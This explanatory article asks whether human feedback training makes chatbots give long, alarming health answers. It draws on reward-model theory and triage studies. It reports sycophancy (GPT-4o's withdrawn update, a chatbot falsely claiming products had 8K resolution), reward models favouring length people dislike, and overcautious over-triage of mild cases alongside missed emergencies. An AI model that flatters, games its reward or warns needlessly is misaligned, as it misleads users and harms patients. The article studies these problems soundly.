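# Does human feedback teach chatbots to give long, alarming answers to health and risk questions?

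## What is the claim, and how do ratings shape answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These programs first learn to continue text from the internet, then go through further training that makes them useful in conversation. In part of that further training, people rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

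People now ask the same chatbots many medical questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot advice on where to seek care, cites a survey of people who use AI for health information, in which 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. One suspicion is that RLHF serves these people badly because raters reward long answers that cover every worst case and mark down short ones that say how likely harm is and reassure when reassurance is warranted.

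### A week of mild headaches

Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has had mild headaches for a week and asks a chatbot whether to worry. The chatbot might write five hundred words, with separate headings for brain tumour, aneurysm, meningitis and carbon monoxide poisoning, explain what each does to the body, and end by urging a prompt visit to a doctor. Even if every sentence is true, this is a worst-case answer, because it lists serious possibilities without conveying how unlikely they are.

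Another answer, only a few lines long, is that a week of mild headaches with no other symptoms is very unlikely to mean anything serious, and that the likelier causes are stress, a cold, too little water or too many painkillers. Rest, fluids, and paracetamol or ibuprofen can help. The person should see a GP if the headaches get worse or keep coming back, and should call an ambulance if one starts suddenly and is extremely painful, or comes with numbness, confusion, trouble speaking, or a stiff neck and a very high temperature. This is calibrated reassurance, which is as strong as the probabilities allow and includes the signs that would change the advice.

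The Brain Tumour Charity (2026), in teaching material for GPs, says that about 0.1% of patients with a headache and no other symptom have a brain tumour. If the patient also has a change in thinking, or a new weakness or loss of vision, the risk rises more than seventyfold, past the roughly 3% at which referral guidelines recommend urgent investigation. *Clinical validation of a spectroscopic liquid biopsy for earlier detection*, a paper on a blood test for brain cancer, gives the same 0.1% for headache alone and reports that the highest published figure is 7.2%, for headache combined with problems of cognition, concentration and confusion. Brain tumours mostly affect people over 50, so the risk for a healthy 30-year-old with only a headache is probably below 0.1%.

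The two answers differ in length, in detail, in the number of hazards they name, in the urgency of their advice and in emotional tone. It is easy to let one of these stand in for another, and they do come apart:

- Length and detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, treat vagueness as a fault separate from wordiness. Their sample vague answer credits exercise with helping weight, body composition, health and well-being; the specific one says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk. The vague answer touches on more topics and carries less information.
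- Hazards and tone. The NHS's *Headaches* page, which Britain's health service publishes for patients, has fifteen entries under its two urgent headings. Yet it begins by telling readers that most headaches go away on their own, and it never mentions a tumour.
- Hazards and urgency. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond when patients push for a particular answer, found many unsafe answers that mentioned a risk or recommended professional care and still gave the user conditional permission to go ahead.
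- Length and urgency. One sentence is enough to frighten someone. In the trials that *Position* (2025) describes, a paper arguing that over-cautious health answers do harm, Google's Gemini mostly responded to a very low rabies risk with an instruction to seek immediate medical attention.

Studies of raters often measure only length, because software can count words more easily than it can measure alarm. Such studies can show that people choose longer answers, but not whether they wanted more information, more hazards listed or a more worried tone.

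### From a rating to a changed chatbot

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the language model against the reward model.

The preferences come in two forms. A thumbs rating is a user's approval or disapproval of a single answer. A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Thumbs ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they are skewed because users choose when to give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer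 that came later. A model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks therefore scored wordy replies above clarifying questions. Meta did not optimise its chatbots directly against that model's scores, and used them only to help rank candidate answers for a training set. These users were chatting with invented characters, so the finding may not carry over to medicine. If it does, users will often leave a question like "Are they getting worse?" unrated, even though it may be the most useful reply to the 30-year-old with headaches.

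A reward model is a model trained on human ratings to predict how well people would rate an answer. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its text output with a single number, the score $r$. To turn pairwise choices into scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

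Suppose the reward model gives the worst-case answer about headaches a score of 1.8 and the calibrated one 1.0. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose the worst-case answer in 69% of comparisons. Scores of 11.8 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, since only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose the worst-case answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the calibrated one, and the larger penalty changes the two scores more.

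The formula doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. A gap of 0.8 could come from thoroughness, tidy headings, length or fear, and the reward model can credit the wrong feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, or sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). They then compared which version people chose with which version reward models scored higher. On average, the exaggerated features had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked features that the reward model favoured. A finished chatbot may therefore have a bias that no rater holds.

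In the last step the chatbot under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to many questions. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The algorithm also penalises the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because a reward model is only reliable on text like the text that it learned from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this trade-off:

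$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_\beta$ is the same probability after training, and β measures how strongly training changes these probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives the worst-case answer to the headache question 30% of the time and the calibrated answer 70% of the time, with the same gap of 0.8. At β = 1, the share of worst-case answers rises to 49%. At β = 3, it rises to 83%, even though raters still prefer the worst-case answer in only 69% of comparisons.

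Optimizing a chatbot too hard for a reward model's scores can make real users engage with it less. The twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot beat its predecessor in more than 70% of comparisons scored by a reward model, but user engagement fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that such win rates should stay below 65%.

Commercial training also mixes many rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become markedly sycophantic. The company believes that this and other changes had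 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings also influenced the decision to launch the update. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. In this case it gave the favourable results more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

Two variants of the pipeline are now common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rubric rewards replace the overall verdict with a checklist of weighted criteria. A grader, usually another language model, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is calculated from those marks, most simply by adding up the points.

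DPO can still inherit a reward model's mistakes, because developers often use a reward model to label the training pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. A long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" scores −3.0312, and a short correct one scores −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer has only a 50.4% chance of winning. But the label records only which answer scored higher, so if the two form a training pair, the wrong one is marked as preferred.

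### Four links that can fail separately

The claim that ratings teach chatbots to alarm people is really a chain of four claims:

1. Raters favour longer answers even where quality does not justify the extra length. Researchers call this length bias.
2. Raters favour alarm as such. Given two answers of equal length and accuracy, they pick the more frightening one.
3. Training amplifies what raters favour.
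4. Deployed chatbots warn too much, and the ratings are the reason.

Raters might reward length without rewarding alarm. Chatbots would then write long answers and might fill them with hazards, since listing rare diseases is an easy way to lengthen an answer about headaches. Users would still get worst-case answers, but a developer could expect to remove much of the alarm by penalising length. If raters reward the alarm itself, the same penalty would produce short, frightening answers.

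One reason to take seriously the idea that raters prefer alarming answers is that they seldom learn how the case turned out. They rate an answer about headaches, for example, moments after reading it, before the headaches have passed or got worse. A user who is wrongly reassured may find out later by falling ill, but one who is needlessly warned rarely learns of the mistake. The headaches fade, or a scan comes back clear and the user feels relieved rather than concluding that the warning was wrong.

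That is an argument about incentives, and the nearest experiment found a drift towards rosy answers, not alarming ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses, using preferences that a simulated judge gave before seeing any outcome. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the advice fell. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and there too the result was flattery. Early ratings can evidently reward bad answers, but shopping experiments can't settle whether they reward alarming answers to medical questions, where the person asking is already frightened.

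Amplification has the strongest theoretical support. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. The proof covers any measurable trait, so it would cover alarm, but their experiments test only agreement with a user's false belief. Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement rarer. By the same reasoning, training would make alarm rarer if reward models scored it even slightly below calm. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where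 p is the share of the starting model's answers that have it, so training would have little effect on a model that almost never writes worst-case answers.

Deployed chatbots can be too cautious or not cautious enough. *CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health advised more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of the cases fit for care at home, but less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies. When a chatbot does warn too much, human ratings may have contributed little. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients who could consult a chatbot before a medical visit, found that the chatbot usually raised cautions about medicines but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. The paper attributes this to safety guardrails, which protect users from acting on unsupervised advice and limit the developer's legal exposure. Neither purpose is a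 reason to avoid recommending a test, whose cost falls on the patient and the health system. A chatbot with those guardrails might well warn the 30-year-old about the side effects of ibuprofen and suggest a brain scan, even if every rater had preferred the calmer answer.

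## When is a warning warranted, and do chatbots warn too much?

Whether a warning is right depends on how likely an emergency is, how bad it would be to miss one, and how bad a false alarm would be. Ten needless trips to hospital are worth it to catch one heart attack, but not to catch one sprained ankle. Counting warnings therefore can't show whether a chatbot warns too much.

### When the odds justify a referral

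Suppose a chatbot must either send someone to emergency care or advise staying at home. Call the probability of an emergency $p$, the cost of a needless referral $C_{FP}$ (for false positive) and the cost of a missed emergency $C_{FN}$ (for false negative). If the chatbot refers the person, the trip is needless with probability $1-p$, so the average cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If it doesn't, the average cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Referral is right when it costs less:

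$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless trip. If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

If missing one emergency is as bad as 99 needless hospital trips, a thousand patients who each have a 0.2% chance of an emergency should stay at home. Sending them all to hospital would cause 998 needless trips, while keeping them at home would miss two emergencies, which is as bad as 198 needless trips. If each patient's chance is 3%, they should all go, even though 97% of them will turn out to be fine. Sending them would cause 970 needless trips, while keeping them at home would miss 30 emergencies, which is as bad as 2,970 needless trips.

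A single missed emergency or false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the reassurance or warning was wrong. The advice has to be judged over many similar patients.

The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio implied by a threshold. The guidelines that recommend urgent investigation for a brain tumour at a risk of roughly 3% imply that a missed tumour is about 32 times as bad as a needless investigation. Anyone who wanted a scan for every headache, at a risk of 0.1%, would have to consider a missed tumour 999 times as bad. No calculation can determine which ratio is correct. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that staff in a crowded city emergency department, staff in a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably prefer different ratios.

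Real triage offers more than two options. A patient may need rest, an appointment in the next few weeks, a doctor tomorrow or an ambulance. Each step up has its own downsides, and so its own threshold. A chatbot can also ask a question first, which is often the easiest way to learn whether someone meets a threshold.

### Reassurance with a safety net

Doctors who reassure patients usually also tell them which symptoms should bring them back, a practice called safety-netting. The calibrated answer about headaches ended with such a list. The most important symptoms to name are those that would raise the risk above the threshold, such as new weakness in someone with a headache.

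A safety net also raises the threshold for sending a patient to hospital. If half the patients with a missed emergency notice one of the named signs and come back in time to avoid harm, a miss is on average as bad as about 50 needless trips instead of 99, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. A patient with a 1.5% chance of an emergency should go to hospital if the only alternative is bare reassurance, but can stay at home with a safety net.

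Telling patients which signs call for emergency care only works for signs they don't already have. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a collection of chatbot mistakes confirmed by clinicians. A person with ischaemic heart disease reports occasional chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs, and asks whether it is anxiety. The model answered that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, and reserved emergency care for "new or severe chest pain", shortness of breath, fainting or cold sweats. It listed the right dangers, but put off a decision that the patient's history and chest symptoms already called for.

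### What a needless warning costs

$C_{FP}$, the harm from a false alarm, is easy to underestimate because it is spread thinly over many people. A needless visit takes the patient's time, often costs money, and occupies a clinician whom someone else may need. *CARE-Bench* cites reviews that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so a needless trip can harm other patients. It also cites research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians override a large share of the warnings from prescribing software. Users who are told "see a doctor" about every complaint might similarly stop taking the advice seriously.

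The evidence for both arguments is indirect. The crowding research covers crowding from any cause, and the alert fatigue research covers professionals at work. Neither shows that chatbots fill waiting rooms or that patients learn to ignore chatbots' warnings.

Anxiety is the most obvious harm of a needless warning, but tests of chatbot triage rarely measure it because they mostly use written cases rather than real patients. If worry doubled the harm of a needless warning, the threshold for warning would rise from 1% to about 2%, as it did when the harm of a miss was halved. A paragraph about aneurysms can upset everyone who reads it, including people who never make a needless trip to get care. Reassurance doesn't always help, since some people with health anxiety seek it again and again.

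### ChatGPT Health at the two extremes

The best-known measurement is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI had launched the month before. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a summary from the team's own institution, Mount Sinai, describes the design. The team created 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, and three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team ran every scenario under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played the symptoms down.

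Each response had to recommend one of four levels of care. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* gives the share of correct recommendations at each level:

| What the patient needed | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| A doctor within a few weeks | 93% | 7% |
| A doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 23.1% |
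| Emergency care | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

Some press reports gave the chatbot's success rates as failure rates. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported "failure" rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, which are the shares that the chatbot got right. Ramaswamy told Fox News that the chatbot had over-triaged roughly two-thirds of the mild cases and under-triaged more than half of the emergencies.

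The scale partly explains why the chatbot was too cautious at one end and not cautious enough at the other. Nobody can under-triage a patient who needs only rest, or over-triage one who needs an ambulance, so any mistake at either end moves the recommendation towards the middle. But a rate of 64.8% is too high to explain by chance when the next level up has an error rate of 7%. The chatbot seems to have favoured recommending a doctor's appointment, whether the patient needed less than that or more.

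Advising an unnecessary appointment is a mild form of over-triage. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency room, and that the 64% figure reflects advice such as booking a doctor's visit when rest was enough. Yamin and colleagues, however, used the published data and counted needless emergency referrals in about 10% of non-emergency cases, so presumably those patients needed a doctor but not a hospital. For the person with mild headaches, the typical error would be "see your GP this month" rather than "call an ambulance", which is over-cautious but not alarming. The figures record only the recommended level of care, not how long the answers were or how worried they sounded.

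The 51.6% figure for missed emergencies comes from only four scenarios. Yamin and colleagues count 64 emergency responses among the 960, with 16 conditions per scenario, and ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of the 64. The figure leaves out 384 borderline responses, where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department at once or a doctor within a day or two. It also leaves out 128 responses to textbook emergencies, which the team ran as a supplement. According to Healthcare Brew, ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection to the emergency room. If it got all 128 textbook responses right, it missed 33 of 192 clear emergencies, or about 17%.

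The failures involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and worsening asthma. In one asthma scenario, the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. It also tended to give less urgent advice when the user, or a friend or relative, played down the symptoms.

Mount Sinai reports that the suicide-crisis banner, which points users to a telephone helpline, appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. Showing the banner more often would not have fixed this, because the problem was which users saw it.

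### Did the test create the failures?

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study's design doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the effect of forcing models to answer with a letter. They gave one asthma emergency to five models, 25 times with the forced letter and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced-letter trials and in all 25 of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the forced-letter trials and all 25 of the others. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

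That large effect came from a single case. Across 17 scenarios the gain was much smaller, with accuracy rising from 63.6% under exam conditions to 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient-style messages. The team couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. Their letter experiment covered only an emergency, so it gives no reason to doubt the 64.8% over-triage rate for mild cases.

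A follow-up weakens the idea that multiple choice always makes chatbots look worse. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, ran reconstructed versions of all 60 scenarios on three small open models. With patient-style descriptions, free answers raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 points for the larger Gemma 3 12B. Some of the larger model's free answers made the advice depend on a missing fact, for example emergency care if the blood pressure is above 180/120, a same-day clinic if it is between 140 and 180, and a review within two weeks otherwise. Such an answer may be sensible when the blood pressure is unknown, but it doesn't match any single option on a four-letter scale.

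### Bad estimates or a bad threshold?

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it underestimates the risk, or because it estimates the risk well but has too high a threshold for referring people. More medical knowledge would help only with the first problem. Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the ChatGPT Health scenarios to distinguish between the two.

They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then worked out how many times worse a missed emergency would have to be than a needless referral to best explain the model's recommendations, given its own probabilities. For instance, a model that starts to refer patients when the probability reaches about 9% behaves as though a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a needless referral, since 1/(1 + 10) is about 9%.

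The main analysis covered the 64 emergencies and 512 clear non-emergencies. The models were very good at ranking patients by risk. When an emergency was paired at random with a non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability in 95–99% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their recommendations differed far more than their rankings. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of non-emergencies. The other three models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94–100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12–28% of non-emergencies.

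Whether 28% is too many depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make a needless referral. A hypothetical Model A, at one end of those ranges, catches all 64 emergencies but makes 143 needless referrals, while a Model B at the other end makes 61 but misses four emergencies.

| If a missed emergency is as bad as | Model A's mistakes cost | Model B's mistakes cost | ChatGPT Health's mistakes cost |
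|---|---|---|---|
| 5 needless trips | 143 trips | 81 trips | 216 trips |
| 99 needless trips | 143 trips | 457 trips | 3,318 trips |

Model A warns too much if a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as a needless trip, and Model B warns too little if it is 99 times as bad. ChatGPT Health does worse than both models at either ratio, and it would beat Model B only if a missed emergency mattered less than a needless trip. People who complain that chatbots warn too much and people who complain that they warn too little may therefore be judging the same behaviour but weighing the two errors differently.

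Yamin and colleagues also showed that a simple instruction can change the threshold. They told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. GPT-5.4 closely followed a wide range of stated ratios, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed. Without a stated ratio, the models favoured avoiding missed emergencies, to degrees ranging from moderate to strong.

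A bad threshold doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the instructions and safeguards the product used with its model. The reanalysis also sorts advice only into emergency care and everything else. Telling a patient who needed rest to book an appointment counts as a correct non-referral, so the reanalysis can't explain why ChatGPT Health over-triaged nearly two-thirds of the mild cases.

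### Chatbots against physicians

The better evidence on needless appointments and tests comes from comparing models with doctors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models three yes-or-no questions: can the patient manage at home, do they need to see a clinician in person, and do they need a test, scan or referral? The cases included Reddit posts in which people described their symptoms, summaries of cancer patients, primary-care scenarios and skin complaints. The physicians gave 7,356 judgements and the models gave about 226,000 responses.

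On the original cases, the best model, GPT-4o, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, about as often as individual physicians did (90.5%). But most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because the correct answer was defined as the one chosen by at least two of three physicians from the same panel. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

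The models differed in how cautious they were. Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several of the others when asked whether a patient could manage at home, but under some rewordings it made considerably more harmful errors. DeepSeek-R1-32B often did badly on both measures when deciding on visits and tests.

The effects of rewording may matter more to a frightened user than the models' average results. Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone, or with hedging and anxious language, while keeping the medical content. They also swapped or removed the patient's gender. These changes often made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care. The emotional tone alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

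An emotional description may be medically relevant, since a patient who sounds distressed may be sicker, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. So a chatbot can give different advice for the same symptoms depending on how the person describes them, even when doctors would not.

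### Several instructions in one answer

A chatbot can also include the right advice but make it hard to find. *CARE-Bench* prints a reply that ChatGPT gave in May 2026 to the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply first advises the user to sit or lie down, sip water and perhaps eat something. It then says to call 911 if the dizziness is new or severe, or comes with any of a dozen other signs, from chest pain to trouble walking. Next it explains strokes and then lists harmless causes. It asks only at the end whether the user feels faint or has a spinning sensation, has eaten, and can walk steadily.

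According to *CARE-Bench*, the right response was to ask for the missing facts immediately and add a brief precaution. The printed reply does ask for them, but a dizzy person has to read through everything else first. Its advice on when to call 911 is also far too broad, because it covers any "new" dizziness, and many people who ask about dizziness have only just become dizzy. Every statement in the reply may be defensible, but the reader still doesn't know whether to eat something or call an ambulance.

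*CARE-Bench* measures how common such errors are with 500 cases reconstructed from real medical dialogues and patient questions. Each case reveals the patient's information in up to three stages. After each stage, the right action is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The main results cover 11 models and 269 stages.

When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised that to 33.5%. But the same instruction reduced the share of self-care cases the models recognised from 54.7% to 45.3%, so shorter answers did not bring calmer advice. Because the instruction also asked for safety, we can't tell from this result what brevity alone would do.

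With the instruction, ten of the eleven models erred towards too much care more often than too little. This is partly because they didn't ask questions, and *CARE-Bench* counts a recommendation to see a doctor as unnecessary care if the patient hasn't yet supplied enough information. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages that didn't call for it and missed 5.5% of those that did, while Gemini Pro recommended unnecessary care in 14.6% and missed needed care in 63.7%.

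These figures have some measurement error. Another language model sorted the answers into the four actions, and two human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with it 95% and 85% of the time. A limit of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, may also have cut off 14.3% of the answers the models gave without the instruction. This would most affect long answers with their main advice at the end.

### What developers report about length and caution

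System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to treat length as a problem in health answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that HealthBench, which grades health answers against checklists, can reward longer answers because they have more chances to meet the criteria, and that unnecessary length can make answers less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the main version of HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and an answer under 2,000 characters gains points at a corresponding rate.

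On the main HealthBench test, average answer length fell by about a fifth, from 1,922 characters for GPT-5.5 Instant to 1,514 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The score before adjustment rose from 50.9 to 52.1, so a developer can shorten health answers without losing points even on a test that favours length. On a separate test of clinicians' questions, answers grew slightly, from 2,775 characters to 2,894. The card's health section gives no separate rate for over-triage or needless alarm, and a shorter answer can still raise an alarming possibility such as a brain tumour.

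Another developer, Anthropic, makes a remark less specific to medicine in its card for Claude Sonnet 5. It reports a marked improvement in sycophancy, except for what it calls "wet blanket" responses. The name suggests needless discouragement, which a developer could plausibly make worse by training too hard against flattery.

### Can any of this be blamed on ratings?

None of these triage studies can show whether human ratings caused the chatbots' behaviour, because they test only finished chatbots. That behaviour also reflects the chatbots' other training, their instructions and, in a product like ChatGPT Health, safeguards that outsiders can't inspect. To isolate the effect of the ratings, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after training on human preferences, using the same patients.

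Two of the papers do suggest a link. Gourabathina and colleagues say one possible explanation is that developers optimise models for helpfulness, harmlessness or human preference without explicitly weighing clinical trade-offs. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to continue text and preference training rewards helpfulness, so neither teaches it to notice what the patient has left out. That fits both the low rate of questions in *CARE-Bench* and Meta's finding that users often left clarifying questions unrated. But the argument is about why chatbots answer too soon, which can produce false comfort as easily as a needless warning.

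The errors don't point to a single cause either. ChatGPT Health missed so many emergencies, and Gemini Pro recommended too little care, which would be hard to explain if ratings pushed every chatbot towards alarm. Ratings might still push some models that way, since developers collect different ratings and use them differently. But Yamin and colleagues found that a model's default balance between missed emergencies and needless referrals also shifts with its reasoning setting, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. Changing that setting doesn't retrain the model on new ratings, so something other than ratings can shift the balance.

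## Do raters and reward models favour longer answers?

In general chat, people choose the longer of two answers a little more often than the shorter one. Reward models favour length more strongly, even where people dislike the extra words. This matters because training optimises a chatbot for the reward model's scores, even when raters would disagree with them.

### What people choose

The simplest test is to count how often the longer of two answers is preferred. If length made no difference, this would happen half the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. The figure was 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided which answer counted as better. Later estimates are similar. *Reward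 Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 57.1% for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and 57.7% for PRISM, a collection of ratings from chatbot users in many countries. The average gap in length can be tiny. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Raters in India also slightly favoured longer answers. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human judgements of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. The raters worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, and most had never worked with chatbot answers. A quarter of the questions were about health, such as how to improve posture to prevent back pain. The preference for longer answers grew with the gap in length, but weakened once the gap passed 100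 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, because many of the models were weak in these languages.

None of these figures holds the quality of the answers constant. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) comes closer. It analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The analysis allowed for which chatbot wrote each answer and for the answer's formatting, vocabulary and readability. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation (a typical gap between two answers), its odds of winning were 8.3% higher, enough to turn an even contest into 52 to 48.

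Length mattered much more when the answers were short. Among answers below the median length of 691 tokens, the same step raised the odds by 44.6%, enough to turn an even contest into 59 to 41. Among longer answers, it raised them by only 6.3%. A calibrated answer about headaches that is only a few lines long falls in the range where extra length seems to help most. But short answers are also the most likely to leave something out, and Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may simply be more complete.

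Bold text (11.0%) and a varied vocabulary (16.8%) were more strongly associated with winning than length was. In a simpler analysis that left out length, the association for bold text was 36% on health questions and 22% across all topics. The health estimate is based on fewer votes, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

People also differ in how much they reward length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated actual answers. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings will blur such differences, so a user who wants a short answer may get a long one because other people rewarded length.

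### What reward models and AI judges choose

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their datasets and had it score several answers to the same question. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.55 for Stack Exchange, where 1 would mean that the score rose perfectly in line with length. The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers less strongly than the Stack Exchange raters did, but their reward model's scores were more strongly correlated with length.

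One reason may be that the WebGPT raters' choices are hard to predict. The reward model matched them only 61.5% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would have matched them 55.7% of the time, about half as far above chance. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' predictions through training. On most pairs, a reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When it scored one much higher, that was usually the longer answer, including in most of the cases it got badly wrong. When the signs of quality are subtle and raters disagree, length is one of the few patterns a model can learn easily.

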